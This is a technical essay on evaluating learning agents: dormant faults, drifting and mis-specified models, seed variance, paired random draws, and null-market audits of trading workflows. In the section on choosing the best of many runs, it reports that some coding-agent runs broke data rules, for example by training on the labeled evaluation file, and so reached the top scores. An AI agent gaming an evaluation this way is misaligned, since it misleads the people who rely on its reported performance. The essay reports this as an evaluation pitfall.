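Sometimes an agent misses a change because the change doesn't affect anything it observes. Suppose the trader sees a return only when it takes a position, and it stops trading when β falls to zero. If β later rises back to 1, the agent's record is the same as if β had stayed at zero, so it could wait forever without detecting the rise. Taking a position of 0.1 now and then would reveal the return, at an expected cost of only 0.005 per step while β is zero.

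Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study this problem in simulated robots. A robot may have a weakened joint that its current task never uses but its next task will need. They call the fault dormant if the current policy would produce the same distribution of observations with or without it. The agent can't learn about a dormant fault by watching, however long it watches, so it has to take test actions that use the joint.

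The method uses a set of test movements, each aimed at one part of the robot. For each movement, it predicts how a healthy robot would respond and how one with a fault in that part would respond. It then measures how far the actual response shifts from the healthy prediction toward the faulty one, and updates the probability that each part is faulty. It chooses the next movement by how much it should reduce the expected loss on future tasks, relative to the movement's cost. A few further movements help estimate how much strength the faulty part has left.

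When every method had the same test budget, this approach detected 75.6% of the faults, compared with 33.9% for random test movements and 32.1% for a fixed schedule of movements. The approach's average delay was also about 27% shorter than that of random testing. In another experiment, increasing the number of test movements allowed before the next task from two to four raised the share of faults it found from 19.8% to 47.5%.

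The method detected only 16.5% of faults in the simulated humanoid, fewer than some competing methods, while even random movements detected 99% in a simple swimming robot. A single detection rate for all robots would hide this difference.

An evaluator with a synthetic environment can check whether a missed change was visible. Paired runs, one with the change and one without, should produce exactly the same observations while the change is dormant. If the observations match, the detector isn't at fault, and the evaluator should consider whether the agent ought to have tested more.

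Finding more faults didn't always lead to better performance. On a four-legged robot, Nguyen and Huynh's method detected 55.5% of the faults and had an average score of 0.973 on the later tasks, while a competing method detected only 6% and scored 0.977. On a two-legged walker, their method detected 73.5% of the faults and scored 0.991, while a competitor detected 77% but scored 0.960. Each robot could fall back on a safe policy when it wasn't confident in a correction, so missing a fault didn't always hurt its performance. Detecting a fault helped only if the robot could compensate for it.

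## Decaying signals and models that were wrong from the start

When a signal fades a little at every step, the agent has no single large change to detect. Each refit uses data from when the signal was stronger, so even a well-designed agent is always somewhat behind. A mis-specified model also causes a loss that refitting can't remove, so this loss is easy to mistake for the effect of decay.

### The best window for refitting

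Suppose β in the trading problem starts at 2 and falls by d = 0.001 per step. The signal has variance 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ = 10. At every step, the agent re-estimates b from the last n steps, weighted equally.

Noise gives the estimate a variance of about σ²/n, which shrinks as the window gets longer. The estimate also lags behind. The steps in the window are on average n/2 steps old, and β was then higher by dn/2. The expected squared error of b is therefore about

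σ²/n + d²n²/4

The slope of this expression in n is −σ²/n² + d²n/2, which is zero at

n = (2σ²/d²)^(1/3)

Here the best window is about 585 steps, which gives a squared error of 0.257. Two thirds of that error comes from noise and one third from lag. Regret is half the squared error, or 0.128 per step.

At step 1,000, β has fallen to 1 and the best possible payoff is 0.5. Agents with different windows compare as follows:

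| Agent | Squared error from noise | Squared error from lag | Regret per step | Payoff per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refits to the last 100 steps | 1.000 | 0.003 | 0.501 | −0.001 |
| Refits to the last 300 steps | 0.333 | 0.023 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Refits to the last 585 steps | 0.171 | 0.086 | 0.128 | 0.372 |
| Refits to the last 1,000 steps | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| Keeps b = 2 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0 |

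The agent that never refits has a regret of 0.5. Refitting with the best window, 585 steps, would reduce this to 0.128, so the other 0.372 comes from failing to refit. An evaluator can measure this split by adding the 585-step agent to the ladder of reference policies. A 100-step window is too short, and the agent that uses it does no better than the one that never refits.

The 585-step agent earns β²/2 − 0.128, so it loses money when β is below about 0.51. A policy that knew β could still profit at those values, but this agent would do better to stop trading or take smaller positions.

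If the signal decays eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the squared error is four times as large. If β decays with a half-life, it falls by less each step, so the best window gets longer as the signal fades.

### Choosing a window without knowing the decay

The same cube root appears in the general theory of learning from drifting data. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the trade-off for classifiers. If the data change by at most Δ per step, the best window is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), where ν measures how flexible the classifier is, so more flexible models need longer windows. The resulting error is proportional to (νΔ)^(1/3), and earlier work showed that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

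Some declines are less severe than the worst case. An agent that assumes a straight-line decline can fit a trend to β as well as a level, which removes the lag but increases the variance of its estimate to about 4σ²/n at the end of the window. In the trading example, the trend-fitting agent beats the 585-step agent once it has about 1,560 steps of steady decline. The regret of 0.128 is therefore a minimum only for agents that weight all past steps in a window equally.

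To choose the window, Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, first test whether the model's coefficients have changed. If the test finds no change, they use all the data. Otherwise they fit a level and a trend to a long stretch of data, then pick the shorter window whose ordinary estimate gives the forecast closest to that fit. They prove that when the coefficients follow a smooth path over the whole record, the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the length of the record. This agrees with the formula above, because spreading the same fall over a longer record makes d proportional to 1/T.

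Mazzetto and Upfal's method chooses a window of recent observations without estimating the drift. It starts with the latest observation and keeps doubling the window until the estimates from the last r and the last 2r observations differ by more than sampling error could explain. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) similarly compares each candidate window with all the shorter ones and keeps the largest in which the shift is still negligible.

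Mazzetto and Upfal prove that their method's error is within a constant factor of the best window's, but this factor can matter in practice. Suppose the trading agent stops doubling its window when the two estimates differ by four standard errors, which is a looser trigger than the proof allows. In a long decline with the same d and σ, it would typically settle on 2,048 steps. Its squared error would be about 1.10, more than four times that of the 585-step agent.

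An evaluator can check the choice of estimation window in a simulation where the true values are known throughout. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) estimates a changing slope in a simulated economy with windows of 40, 80 and 160 periods. The middle window had the smallest error, because the shortest gave erratic estimates and the longest gave smooth estimates that lagged the true slope. Nobody can make this comparison for the published stock strategies that decayed, because their true signal strength is never known.

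### Old experience as a hidden window

Many reinforcement-learning agents have no explicit window, but they store past experience and train on it repeatedly. If the world has changed, some of that experience is wrong. Störck and colleagues point out that outdated information can also remain in the agent's neural network weights, so clearing the store may not be enough.

Their remedy makes the agent forget gradually. During training, it moves the agent's estimates of future reward in randomly chosen states toward a fixed baseline. New experience corrects the estimates for states the agent still visits, while the estimates for states it no longer visits drift to the baseline. Adding this to two standard algorithms raised the average reward on all six changing tasks.

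PPO, which doesn't reuse old experience, had the highest average reward on three of the six tasks. That fits the idea that stale data were part of the problem. But PPO failed to learn the box-choosing task, and its score on a pole-balancing task dropped sharply late in the run, so discarding old data doesn't guarantee that an agent will adapt.

### The permanent cost of a missing variable

World B is an example of a missing variable, and the loss has a general formula. Suppose returns follow r = βx + δw + noise, where x and w each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. The agent sees x but not w.

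Part of w is predictable from x, namely ρx. The remainder, u, is unrelated to x and has variance 1 − ρ². Substituting w = ρx + u gives

r = (β + δρ)x + δu + noise

With unlimited data, the agent learns b = β + δρ and makes the best possible use of x. It still misses δu, which has variance δ²(1 − ρ²). In this problem, the best payoff is half the variance of the predictable part of the return, so leaving out w costs

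δ²(1 − ρ²)/2 per step.

This matches the loss in world B, which is 0.045 before the change and 0.125 after it. The formula does not include β, the noise or the amount of data. The loss is zero only if w has no effect on returns or x is a perfect proxy for w.

### How one can pass for the other

If the change in world B were spread over 4,000 steps, the missing variable would look like a signal losing 0.0001 of its strength per step.

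A model with the wrong shape can create the same impression. In the earlier example, the average return equals x between −1 and 1 but is flat outside that range. If x is normally distributed, the slope of the best straight line equals the share of signals between −1 and 1. That slope falls from 0.95 to 0.38 when the standard deviation of x rises from 0.5 to 2. An agent that refits a straight line would report that the signal had lost more than half its strength, even though only the size of the signals had changed.

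Granger (2008), in *Non-Linear Models*, shows that a linear model with changing coefficients can approximate any non-linear model. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability* (2025) argues that changing coefficients in linear models of the economy may therefore be a sign that the true relations are non-linear, though economists often read them as evidence that policy rules or regimes have changed.

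A decaying signal can also be mistaken for a model that was wrong from the start. Suppose β is falling while trading volume happens to rise. A model that lets the effect of x depend on volume will fit the data better, and its builder may conclude that the original model should have included volume all along. In a synthetic market, the evaluator can hold volume constant while β falls, and the volume term then stops improving the fit.

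A gain from refitting does not prove that the world changed. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) show in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that an agent that keeps adapting can beat any agent that settles on one answer, even if the problem never changes. They demonstrate this in a simple constructed problem and in the board game Go.

In a small example using the flat-ended return rule, the standard deviation of x alternates between 0.5 and 2 in long stretches of equal length, and there is no estimation error. The best fixed line earns 0.184 per step. Refitting the line in each stretch raises this to 0.204, while a curve of the correct shape earns 0.243 and never needs refitting. Refitting therefore recovers about a third of what the fixed line loses relative to the curve.

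Whether a world counts as changing can depend on the agent. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) defines change relative to what an agent can remember, so the same world may be changing for an agent with limited memory but not for one with unlimited memory. According to *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), an agent too small to learn the full solution should keep updating an approximate one, even though its model will always be wrong.

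### Tests that tell them apart

To separate decay from mis-specification, the evaluator can hold every parameter of the environment at its value from when the agent was doing badly and let the agent continue to learn. As data accumulate, the agent's regret will shrink toward zero if only decay was hurting it, but will level off above zero if its model is mis-specified.

Worlds A and B show the difference. With their parameters frozen after the change, an agent that has 100 steps of new data has a regret of about 0.006 in world A and 0.131 in world B. After 10,000 steps, regret is below 0.0001 in world A but still 0.125 in world B. (The slope in world A fell all at once, but the result would be the same after a gradual fall.)

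The agent scores the same in both worlds, so the test needs a reference policy that sees w. The agent in world B would appear to have no flaw if it were compared with the best policy that sees only x.

The agent must also be able to use the extra data. The 585-step agent has the correct model, but in a frozen world with σ = 10 its regret levels off at about 0.085 because it discards everything older than its window. This plateau looks like mis-specification. Doubling the window distinguishes noise from a missing variable, because it halves the regret caused by noise but doesn't change the regret caused by a missing variable.

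The values the evaluator freezes also matter. With the flat-ended return rule, the best straight line loses only about 0.001 per step when the standard deviation of x is 0.5, but 0.077 when it is 2.

A persistent shortfall can also arise when the model is adequate but training doesn't find its best settings. In a simple test environment, the evaluator can calculate the best value of b from the generator and set it directly. If regret disappears, training was at fault, but if it remains, better training would not have helped.

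### Regimes that are hard to see in the inputs

An agent may also fail because its inputs barely show the difference between regimes. In *FinRegimeBench*, Han and Qu (2026) tested 13 methods that learn to summarize market data without regime labels. On real data, they had to judge the methods against stand-ins for regimes, such as levels of a volatility index. They also generated artificial markets so they could compare the results with the true regimes.

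Each artificial market had 30 assets and switched among three regimes: calm, stress and recovery. Each regime lasted 60 trading days on average. In one set of markets, the regimes differed in level, meaning how volatile the assets were and how closely they moved together. In the standard version, daily volatility was 0.8% in the calm regime and 2.0% in the stress regime.

In the other set, volatility and correlation were the same in every regime, and only the dynamics of the factor that moved all the assets differed. In the calm regime, the factor's value on one day was unrelated to its value the day before. Under stress it tended to continue in the same direction, and in recovery it tended to reverse.

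The inputs were 30 numbers describing volatility and correlation over the previous 30 days. Each method turned these into a shorter summary, and a standard clustering program sorted the days into three groups. The baseline clustered the 30 numbers directly. The score measures how well the groups match the true regimes, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Han and Qu trained each method with five seeds at three sizes of difference between the regimes, where 1 is the standard size.

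| Method | Level, size 0.5 | Level, size 1 | Level, size 2 | Dynamics, size 0.5 | Dynamics, size 1 | Dynamics, size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.174 | 0.279 | 0.359 | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| TNC-style | 0.246 | 0.413 | 0.451 | 0.008 | 0.099 | 0.180 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.215 | 0.350 | 0.410 | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.124 |
| BT+VH | 0.219 | 0.348 | 0.410 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.126 |
| VICReg-Hard | 0.216 | 0.315 | 0.369 | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.161 |

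Only these four methods beat the baseline at every size of level difference. The best, TNC-style, trains a network to recognize which stretches of data are close together in time. Seven of the other methods did worse than the baseline at every size. One of those seven scored only 0.014 when the regimes were furthest apart, having lost nearly all the information that simple clustering could find in the same inputs.

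None of the methods recovered the dynamics-only regimes well. All 13 beat the baseline of zero at the two smaller sizes, but this means little because every score was below 0.1. Even at the largest size, where the day-to-day correlation of the common factor was 0.95 under stress and −0.95 in recovery, the best score was 0.180.

The inputs describe levels, not dynamics, but they still held some information about the dynamics that the standard clustering missed. Han and Qu also used the true regimes to choose the best of six ways to cluster the baseline's 30 numbers. This raised the baseline's score on the largest dynamics difference from 0.050 to 0.214, above any learned method with the standard clustering. An agent in a real market couldn't choose its clustering this way, because it wouldn't have the true regimes.

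The ranking of the methods is uncertain because Han and Qu generated only one market for each condition. The five seeds varied only the training, and the 1,000 test days contained only about 17 regime periods. VICReg-TN and SimCLR+VC were the only main methods that beat the baseline on average on real data from 2023–24, but in the artificial markets both trailed it on level differences of every size. Generating more markets would easily show how much of the ranking is due to chance.

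### Bugs in the training program

Evaluators can plant faults in the training program as well as in the test environment. Software engineers call this mutation testing. They put small bugs into a working program and check whether their tests detect them.

Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) based the planted bugs in *µPRL* on real ones. They went through 2,787 items from GitHub and Stack Exchange, where developers described problems with reinforcement learning, and sorted the genuine faults into 48 types. They used these types to design 15 kinds of planted bug and implemented eight. One cuts training short, and another changes how much the agent values future rewards.

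For each bug, the researchers trained 10 pairs of agents, each with one healthy agent and one faulty one. Both agents in a pair had the same seed and sequence of starting positions. The researchers counted a bug as detected if the faulty agent succeeded significantly less often in at least half of the pairs, leaving out pairs in which the faulty agent did better.

Many bugs did no visible harm in an easy task. When Thomas and colleagues replayed the training positions, they detected only 10% of the bug settings for PPO in CartPole, compared with 85% in a lunar-landing task. A good score in a simple environment is therefore weak evidence that the training program is correct.

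The starting positions mattered as much as the task. A weak set of tests used the positions that the healthy agent handled most easily, while a strong set used positions that a neural network predicted would cause failures. In the lunar-landing task, the strong tests caught 70% of the PPO agents whose training had been cut short, while the weak tests caught none.

Two of the real fault types closely resemble the problems discussed above. If the store of past experience is too large, the agent keeps using outdated data, as it would with a window that is too long. If the description of the world leaves out something important, the agent has a missing variable. But the eight implemented bugs include neither fault, so these experiments don't show how well tests would catch them.

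Detecting a bug is also easier than identifying it. Thomas and colleagues' tests show that a faulty agent does worse than the same agent without the bug, but many bugs could lower the success rate by the same amount. In practice, the owner has no bug-free version to compare the faulty agent with.

Little research has addressed that second step. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, found only one earlier study that tried to diagnose faults in systems run by a learned policy. That study assumed that faults were permanent and that both the policy and the environment were deterministic. Natan and colleagues therefore built a benchmark from seven standard tasks, including CartPole and the frozen lake, with faults that can be intermittent and with stochastic policies and environments.

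Randomness makes diagnosis much harder. Suppose the agent on the frozen lake tries to go left, but a fault sends the command "up" instead. If an agent moves as commanded 70% of the time and slips to each side 15% of the time, a healthy agent could move left, up or down, while the faulty one could move up, left or right. Only a move to the right proves the fault, and the faulty agent moves right 15% of the time. An intermittent fault takes even longer to prove.

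The benchmark introduces faults only while the agent is acting, by replacing the action its policy chose with another. It doesn't cover bugs in training, and its underlying definition of a fault would miss them. Natan and colleagues look for a fault when the observations are unlikely given the agent's policy and a simulator of the world. A badly trained agent that faithfully follows its bad policy produces the expected observations, so nothing appears wrong. If the world changes, the simulator is out of date and a healthy agent can look faulty.

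## Chance: worlds without a signal and repeated runs

An intermittent fault is hard to prove because agents without one also have bad runs. Every other cause is hard to prove for the same reason, so before blaming a change, a fading signal or a missing variable, an evaluator needs to know how far performance could fall by chance alone.

Luck can affect an agent's score in three ways. Noise in the world can make a good agent score badly for a while. Random draws during training can leave one agent weaker than another of the same design. And the best scorer among many candidates tends to be a lucky one. A longer run averages out only the noise in the world. Averaging over several trained agents evens out the training luck, and testing the winner on fresh data removes the selection luck.

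### What shared draws save

Suppose the trading agent keeps b = 1, the signal has variance 1 and the noise in returns has a standard deviation of 10. If β falls from 1 to 0.25, the expected payoff falls from 0.5 to −0.25 per step, a loss of 0.75. The evaluator runs the world with and without the change until this loss is twice its standard error.

With b = 1, the payoff of one step is

(β − ½)·x² + x·noise

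The noise term has a variance of 1 × 100 = 100. The other term has a variance of at most 0.5, which is small enough to ignore. If the two worlds are independent and run for n steps each, the difference between their average payoffs has a variance of 200/n. Setting 0.75 = 2√(200/n) gives

n = 4 × 200/0.75² ≈ 1,420 steps in each world.

If both worlds use the same signals and noise, the x·noise term cancels, and the difference between the worlds at each step is 0.75x². For a standard normal signal, x² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the difference has mean 0.75 and variance 0.75² × 2 = 1.125. The mean equals two standard errors when 0.75 = 2√(1.125/n), which gives n = 8 steps.

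That last equation does not depend on the size of the loss, so about eight steps are enough for a fall in β of any size. In independent worlds, a loss half as large takes four times as many steps.

The difference between the scores of two paired runs has variance σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀, where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two scores and ρ is their correlation. If the standard deviations are equal, estimating the mean difference with the same precision without pairing takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many runs. In the trading example, ρ is about 0.994 and the factor is about 178.

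Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured this correlation in a simulated economy where a government learns its tax policy, with or without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. If both conditions have the same standard deviation, pairing runs by seed gives the same precision as roughly 3 to 140 times as many independent runs.

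When the government aimed for both output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The paired analysis gave a range of 0.027 to 0.052 for this reduction. An analysis of the same 44 runs that ignored the pairing gave a range from a rise of 0.018 to a reduction of 0.097, which includes the possibility of no effect.

### When pairing saves less

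The eight-step result assumes that the agent doesn't respond to the change. Suppose it has learned b = 0.25 in the changed world. Its positions differ between the two worlds, so three quarters of the term x·noise stays in the difference. The loss is also smaller, at about 0.47 per step. Detecting it takes about 1,030 steps with shared draws and 1,940 with independent ones, so sharing draws reduces the number of steps by a little under half.

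Pairing can make the comparison noisier if the same draws help one agent and hurt the other. An agent with b = 1 and one with b = −1 take opposite positions, so on shared draws their noise terms have opposite signs. The noise in the difference then has a variance of 400 per step, compared with 200 on independent draws.

Random draws can also become misaligned between runs. Separate random streams keep the signals and noise unchanged when the evaluator switches off a shock, but the order of draws within each stream still matters. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a placebo vaccine in a simulated epidemic. The program draws an extra number for each vaccinated person, and these extra draws alone change the course of the epidemic.

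Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and an identifier for the event, such as "person 12 meets person 40 on day 3", so that the event gets the same number whatever happened before it. An evaluator can use the placebo to check this by comparing a run without a change to a run with a change of size zero. If the two runs differ, the draws are misaligned, but identical runs don't prove that a real change would leave them aligned. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes an earlier method that aligned the draws in disease models. The method helped most in small populations but still reduced noise with 10,000 simulated people.

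Much of the randomness in hosted language models is outside the evaluator's control. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran coding agents on such models, and the seed they recorded was a label that no program used. Runs can still differ at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model always choose its most likely next token. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) describe two runs at temperature 0 that produced the same first 93 tokens. A small difference in wording then led to different searches of the code, and only one run solved the task.

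Random draws can also be shared during training. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, trained a language-model agent by comparing several attempts at the same task, and gave all the attempts in a group the same schedule of tool failures. If the schedule accounts for a share λ of the variance in rewards, sharing it multiplies the variance of the difference between two attempts' rewards by 1 − λ. But sharing can still make the training updates noisier. In a small example, the grader wrongly fails 10% of correct answers. When that error is shared across a group, a single occurrence can eliminate the whole group's update. Sharing it lowered the variance of reward comparisons by 9% but raised the variance of the updates 2.2-fold.

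In the full experiment with tool failures, shared schedules raised final success by 5.1 percentage points on average and helped in all three seeds, but they did not meet the main criterion Sakib had registered in advance. If shared schedules had no effect, the differences in all three seeds would still have the same sign by chance one time in four.

### Luck in training

The scores of Chaouki and colleagues' trading agents varied widely when only the training seed differed. An evaluator can separate this variation from noise in the test by testing each trained agent more than once.

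*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) compared agents with and without recurrent memory on a small grid, where an agent sees only nearby squares and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. With 30 seeds for each type, the agents with memory succeeded 84.0% of the time and those without succeeded 58.9% of the time.

Three more tests of every agent showed that noise in a single test explained 25% of the variation in this gap across seeds. The rest came from real differences between the trained agents, which more testing can't average out. With one test per agent, detecting a true gap of 20 points takes 3 pairs of agents, 10 points takes 11, and 5 points takes 43.

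A pass-or-fail verdict is much less reliable. The study counted a task as "acquired" if an agent reached a success rate of about 75% at two checks in a row. Repeating the checks on the same saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Test noise explained 76% of the variation in verdicts, so detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that pass would take 93 pairs.

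More seeds reduce only some kinds of uncertainty. The test used 64 maps, and some were harder than others. For a claim about new maps, the margin of error for the agents without memory would stay above 7 points unless the test used more maps, no matter how many of these agents Reveron-Fonseca trained.

The gap between the two types of agent was far too large to be luck. The recurrent agent, which had memory, apparently used it mostly to track how many steps had passed, and memory of the surroundings was not the main cause of the gap. In a second experiment, Reveron-Fonseca told an agent without memory how many steps had passed. On new maps it succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 65.1% without that information and 95.0% for the recurrent agent.

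### How many runs are enough

The usual calculation asks for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, each agent needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/Δ² runs.

This is stricter than the two-standard-error rule used above. After 1,420 steps, the expected loss is two standard errors, so about half of all experiments would still miss it. An 80% chance of detecting the loss requires about 2,790 steps in each independent world.

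*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, applies the formula with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds. The table compares its results with recent figures for other agents.

| What the study compares | Difference to detect | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained language models, *What Broke & Why* | 5, 3 or 2 points | 16, 44 or 99 |
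| Small grid agents in pairs, Reveron-Fonseca | 20, 10 or 5 points | 3, 11 or 43 |
| Coding agents on 500 tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues | 2 or 1 points | 9 or 36 |
| Coding agents on one task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | The differences they observed | 39 to 113 |

The figures for 500 tasks look low because each run averages over all the tasks, so nine runs mean 4,500 attempts. Even so, the best and worst scores from ten runs of the same coding agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. A reported gain of two or three points from a single run could easily be luck.

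Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The typical standard deviation among runs of the same combination was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. When two combinations were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

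Results from only a few seeds can also look more precise than they are. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compared results from 3 and 20 seeds. On two of its eight tasks, the confidence interval was narrower with three seeds because those three happened to give similar results, while the next 17 gave different ones. Ten seeds gave an interval of about 5% on the easiest tasks but 30% on the hardest, so no fixed number of seeds suits every task.

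*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds. The evaluator uses the pilot to estimate the spread of the paired differences, decides on the smallest difference that matters, and calculates how many seeds to run.

It also matters what counts as one observation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) counts each training seed as one, because testing one trained model on 200 questions doesn't show how 200 trained models would perform. For agents that trade without further training, the number of price histories may matter most. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) tested language models on ten synthetic price histories per setting. Differences between a model's repeated answers on the same history accounted for only about 17% of the variance on average, so adding histories would usually reduce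 the uncertainty more than repeating the question.

### Choosing the best of many

Picking the best of several attempts can bring a real gain. In the flight-delay task, the best of three rule-abiding programs, chosen on a separate evaluation set, scored 0.0081 higher than a single attempt when tested on data new to the agents. The scale runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. A perfect choice among three normally distributed results would gain about 0.009, so the selection achieved nearly all the possible benefit. The programs differed in quality, and the evaluation set was good enough to tell them apart.

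Choosing the highest-scoring run also favors faults that raise the score. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about data, for example by training on the labeled evaluation file, and these ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend rejecting such runs before choosing the best.

If none of the candidates has any skill, the whole gain from selection is luck. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* measures this in a market of pure noise. It scores each trading rule by dividing the average profit by its standard error and ignoring the sign, and it counts a score above 1.96 as significant. Each simulation picks the candidate with the highest score on one stretch of data, then tests it on a later stretch.

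| Candidates | Average best score when chosen | How often the winner looks significant | Its average score on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 5.3% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 40.2% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 2.79 | 99.9% | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 100% | 0.80 |

The third column is easy to predict. Each useless rule has a 95% chance of looking insignificant, so the chance that at least one of 100 independent rules looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The scores on fresh data stay near 0.80, the average absolute value of a standard normal variable.

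The best score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of tries. Ignoring smaller factors, the chance that a standard normal score exceeds z falls like e^(−z²/2). With K candidates and two possible signs, about 2K·e^(−z²/2) scores exceed z. This number falls to one at

z = √(2 ln 2K)

For 100 candidates the formula gives 3.26, somewhat above the simulated 2.79, but it gets the growth about right. Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates adds 0.64 in the formula and 0.69 in the simulation. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's score when chosen was typically 3.33 times its score on fresh data, leaving out runs where the fresh score was below 0.5. (The text of the paper gives 5.12, but its tables give 3.33.)

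Similar candidates count as fewer tries. When the simulation sorted 500 rules into ten groups of identical rules, the average best score was 1.90, the same as for ten independent rules. Nikolopoulos estimates the effective number of tries from the correlations between candidates, but the estimate can be far too low. For 400 settings of a machine-learning program, it was about 3, but the best setting had an average score of 2.56 and looked significant in 88.2% of simulations, about what 50 independent tries would produce.

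Singling out the worst part of a run can also make a working agent look as if it has failed. Over 10,000 steps in the noisy trading problem, an agent with the correct b = 1 has 100 blocks of 100 steps. The block averages have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1, so the worst block typically averages about −2 per step. An owner who notices that block afterwards should compare it with the worst blocks from equally long runs without a change, rather than with an ordinary block.

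### Worlds with nothing to find

Pure noise is only one way to build a null environment. Nikolopoulos uses five, each aimed at a different fault.

| World | How it produces returns | Fault it is meant to expose |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | Independent normal draws with mean zero | Picking the luckiest candidate |
| Volatility regimes | Mean zero, with one regime three times as volatile as the other | Scaling data with knowledge of future volatility |
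| Bid–ask bounce | Each recorded return partly reverses the one before | Timing errors and profits at unavailable prices |
| Single factor | A market-wide factor with mean zero, plus noise | Mistaking exposure to the market for skill |
| Volatility clustering | Mean zero, with large moves tending to follow large moves | Misjudging risk and statistical uncertainty |

The bid–ask bounce is a placebo because nobody can profit from its pattern. In real markets, recorded trades switch between the price at which dealers buy and the higher price at which they sell. A recorded rise therefore tends to reverse even if the asset's value hasn't moved. In the synthetic version, the correlation between successive returns is −0.4.

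Nikolopoulos ran several simple rules 1,000 times each in four of these worlds. The table gives the share of runs in which each rule looked significant on fresh data, which should be about 5%.

| Rule | White noise | Volatility regimes | Bid–ask bounce | Single factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades at random | 4.6% | 4.8% | 6.9% | 5.3% |
| Best of 100 useless rules | 5.5% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
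| Bets against the last move | 4.1% | 5.5% | 100% | 6.5% |
| Sees the next return | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the factor | 4.3% | 4.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% |

The rule that bets against the last move would have passed if white noise had been the only test. The rule that follows the factor passed in every world, including the one designed to expose it. The factor in that world has an average return of zero, so following it earns no average profit that could be mistaken for skill. A factor with a positive average return would test for this fault better.

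### The two-stage audit

In the first stage of the audit, the evaluator runs the entire workflow, from preparing the data to placing the trades, in each of five null worlds. The workflow fails if, in any of them, its winner's score on fresh data exceeds the 99th percentile of scores without a signal for that world. This limit keeps the overall rate of false alarms at 5% or less.

As written, the rule sets that limit from the workflow's own runs in the null world, which could hide the fault. The trading rule that sees the next return scores about 42 on average in white noise, so a limit based on its own scores would be above 42, and the trading rule would nearly always pass. In the published diagnoses, Nikolopoulos avoided this problem by taking the limits from the random trader.

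Workflows that pass are then tested on real data. Each selects its best candidate on an earlier period and trades it in a later one, and the audit measures how far the score drops. In white noise with 100 independent candidates, the average drop is 2.79 − 0.82 = 1.97, so a drop of about 2 is normal. The audit flags a drop only if it exceeds the 99th percentile of drops in null worlds. The evaluator should simulate these worlds with the same number of candidates and the same length of data.

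Null worlds can also help explain an agent's behavior. A deep-learning model that traded an S&P 500 fund beat holding the fund by only 0.39% per year, which could easily be chance. It took positions on 69.4% of calm days and 88.7% of volatile ones, a pattern that could look like skill at finding opportunities in turbulent markets.

Nikolopoulos ran the same program in 30 artificial markets that had volatility clustering but no signal. The program traded on 68.9% of calm days and 79.1% of volatile ones, because larger swings in its inputs pushed its output past fixed trading thresholds more often. Nikolopoulos considers the pattern purely mechanical, but the artificial markets reproduced only about half of the original increase.

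### What a pass leaves open

An agent that never trades passes every null test. Passing shows that a workflow doesn't produce the tested kinds of false success, but its agent may still have no skill, or too little to cover trading costs.

Some faults can't appear in these worlds. A language model that has memorized real stock prices can't use them in a generated market, so it could pass the first stage and still benefit from leaked knowledge in a historical test.

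The significance test on fresh data can also miss real signals. In another simulation, Nikolopoulos planted a signal in which a large move partly continued the next day. When a quarter of the move carried over and any move above one standard deviation counted as large, the test detected the signal in every run. When only moves above three standard deviations counted, it detected the signal in 6.5% of runs, barely more than the false-alarm rate. Of the roughly 1,000 days in the test period, only about three would typically follow such a large move.

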